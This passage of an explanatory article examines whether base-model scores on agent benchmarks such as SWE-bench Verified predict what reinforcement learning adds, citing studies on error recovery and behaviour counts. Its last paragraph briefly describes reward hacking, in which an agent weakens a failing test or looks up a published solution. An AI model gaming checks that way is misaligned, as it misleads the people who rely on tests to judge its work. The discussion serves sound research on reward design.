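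In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a clearer lead for trained agents on four interactive benchmarks covering coding, function calls, database queries and a grid game. The trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. When the researchers fixed the attempts at eight and cut the number of turns, the lead shrank and on some tasks reversed.

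To see where the trained model's lead came from, the researchers placed the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-4B in the same situations and scored 16 sampled actions from each. The trained model had the better actions in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of grid-game situations. Right after a deliberately inserted mistake, it had the better actions in 67.3% of coding situations and 65.7% of game situations. Starting from those mistakes, it solved 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model, and 51.3% of the games, compared with 38.6%.

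So the training mainly taught the agents to recover from errors, without improving their ordinary steps. A test that scores a base model's next step, given a competent agent's previous steps, would not measure most of this improvement. However, as in the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, the training probably did not start from a purely pretrained model. Zhu and colleagues use "base" for the model before reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-4B is the name of the post-trained release.

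### Why many attempts tell less about long runs

For a short answer, a researcher can sample a model thousands of times and see fairly well what it can produce. This works much less well for long runs, because small differences at each step multiply. For example, if one bad step ruins a run, training that raises the chance of an adequate step from 90% to 97% can make a long run several times more likely to succeed.

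| Task | Attempts | At 90% per step | At 97% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 4 | 99.99% | Almost 100% |
| 100 steps | 1 | 0.003% | 4.8% |
| 100 steps | 128 | 0.3% | 99.8% |

On the one-step task, both models succeed within a few attempts, so a researcher would conclude that training had only made an existing ability more reliable. On the 100-step task, the untrained model almost always fails even with 128 attempts, so the same improvement looks like a new ability. Real agents can recover from a bad step, which reduces this effect, but training also improved recovery in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Task length may therefore explain part of the disagreement between the mathematics studies and the agent studies.

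Zhu and colleagues measured something similar on Terminal-Bench. The untrained model assigned the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own, with an average negative log-probability of 12.20 compared with 10.25. These differences added up over complete successful runs, and the trained model gave its own runs a log-probability about 228 higher than the untrained model did, a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹ in probability if the logarithms are natural.

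That number doesn't show that the untrained model could never solve the tasks. A model tends to give its own text a higher probability than another model would, and the gap grows as the text gets longer. Many other runs might also have solved the same tasks, and pass@k counts all of them.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. In ASAP, eight runs on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified take up to 120,000 model calls. With 8,192 attempts per task, the most that Wu and colleagues used for mathematics, the same test would take up to 123 million calls. Prefix-conditioned pass@K avoids this problem by having the base model write only the last few steps.

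Qin and colleagues gave base models only eight attempts per task, and the results don't settle whether the base model limits the later agent. Base Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 56.2% of tasks at least once in eight runs, more than the 49.4% that its post-trained version solved per run in SWE-agent. Base MiMo-V2.5 solved 59.4%, well below its post-trained version's 74.0%. Its score was still rising, but each doubling of the attempts added less than the one before (8.8, 7.3 and 5.6 points). The score might reach 74% after hundreds of attempts or level off below that.

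### What changes in the agent's behaviour

The logs from these runs show which habits were present before post-training. Qin and colleagues counted several kinds of behaviour in the base and post-trained versions of both models on SWE-bench Verified. The figures are percentages.

| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a valid source edit | 70.0 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
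| Actively runs tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Makes a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Explicitly submits | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Leaves an empty patch | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |
| Changes exactly the files in the human fix | 44.9 | 61.1 | 57.4 | 72.1 |

The base models ran in ASAP, which provides opening steps and hints, while the post-trained versions ran in the ordinary SWE-agent harness. Qin and colleagues therefore present the comparison as a description, not as a measurement of the effect of post-training. The help in ASAP probably raised the base models' editing figures, since one hint is to edit a source file.

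The base models often ran tests, and they showed every behaviour in the table at least some of the time. This fits the idea that post-training selects and strengthens existing behaviours. After post-training, both models made new edits following a failed test about twice as often, which agrees with the finding that reinforcement learning particularly improves recovery. But the logs can't show that post-training added nothing, because a model may make an edit both before and after post-training but understand the bug only after.

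The two models also improved in different ways. Base MiMo solved about 61% of the tasks on which it made a valid edit. At that rate, editing in 96.3% of runs would by itself have raised its overall score from 37.7% to about 58%, more than half of the way to 74%. The same calculation explains only about 30% of Qwen's gain. The calculation generously assumes that the additional edits fell on tasks no harder than the others, but its results match the earlier diagnosis that MiMo explored for too long and Qwen wrote less accurate patches.

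Post-trained Qwen still failed to submit in almost half of its runs, which may partly explain why it scored about 20 points lower in SWE-agent than in its developer's published result. These failures also show that post-training doesn't necessarily make a behavior reliable in every harness.

### Reading an early score under either view

A high early score is a promising sign whichever view is right. If a base model solves a task in one run out of eight, reinforcement learning has successes to reinforce, so a developer can reasonably expect the later agent to solve that kind of task more reliably. The score doesn't set an upper limit on the later agent's ability, since fine-tuning on a stronger agent's runs can teach it new solutions and training may combine skills in new ways.

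The two views differ on what low scores imply. Under the ceiling view, a base model that fails after many attempts in a suitable format is a poor candidate for reinforcement learning alone, though it may be a good one if the developer first fine-tunes it on a stronger agent's runs. Under the other view, reinforcement learning can also combine existing skills, so failure on whole tasks is weaker evidence against the model, and the developer should check whether it can do the separate parts before rejecting it. Under either view, scoring zero on a handful of long runs is not enough to reject a model, because even one that gets most steps right may fail every time.

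On either view, a base model's score on these tests is weak evidence of whether the agent trained from it will keep track of a task over several hundred steps. ASAP stops a run after 30 steps and prefix-conditioned pass@K stops after three, while the advantage of the trained agents in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues appeared late in their runs.

The scores also don't predict how the trained agent will behave, since that depends on what the training rewards. An agent can make the failing parse_port test pass by fixing the function or by weakening the test. If the reward depends only on whether the test passes, training can strengthen either habit, and the base model's score would be the same in both cases. Qin and colleagues found attempts to look up a published solution in only about one base-model run in 1,400, but reinforcement learning can involve many thousands of runs, which may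 be enough for a poorly designed reward to strengthen even a habit this rare.
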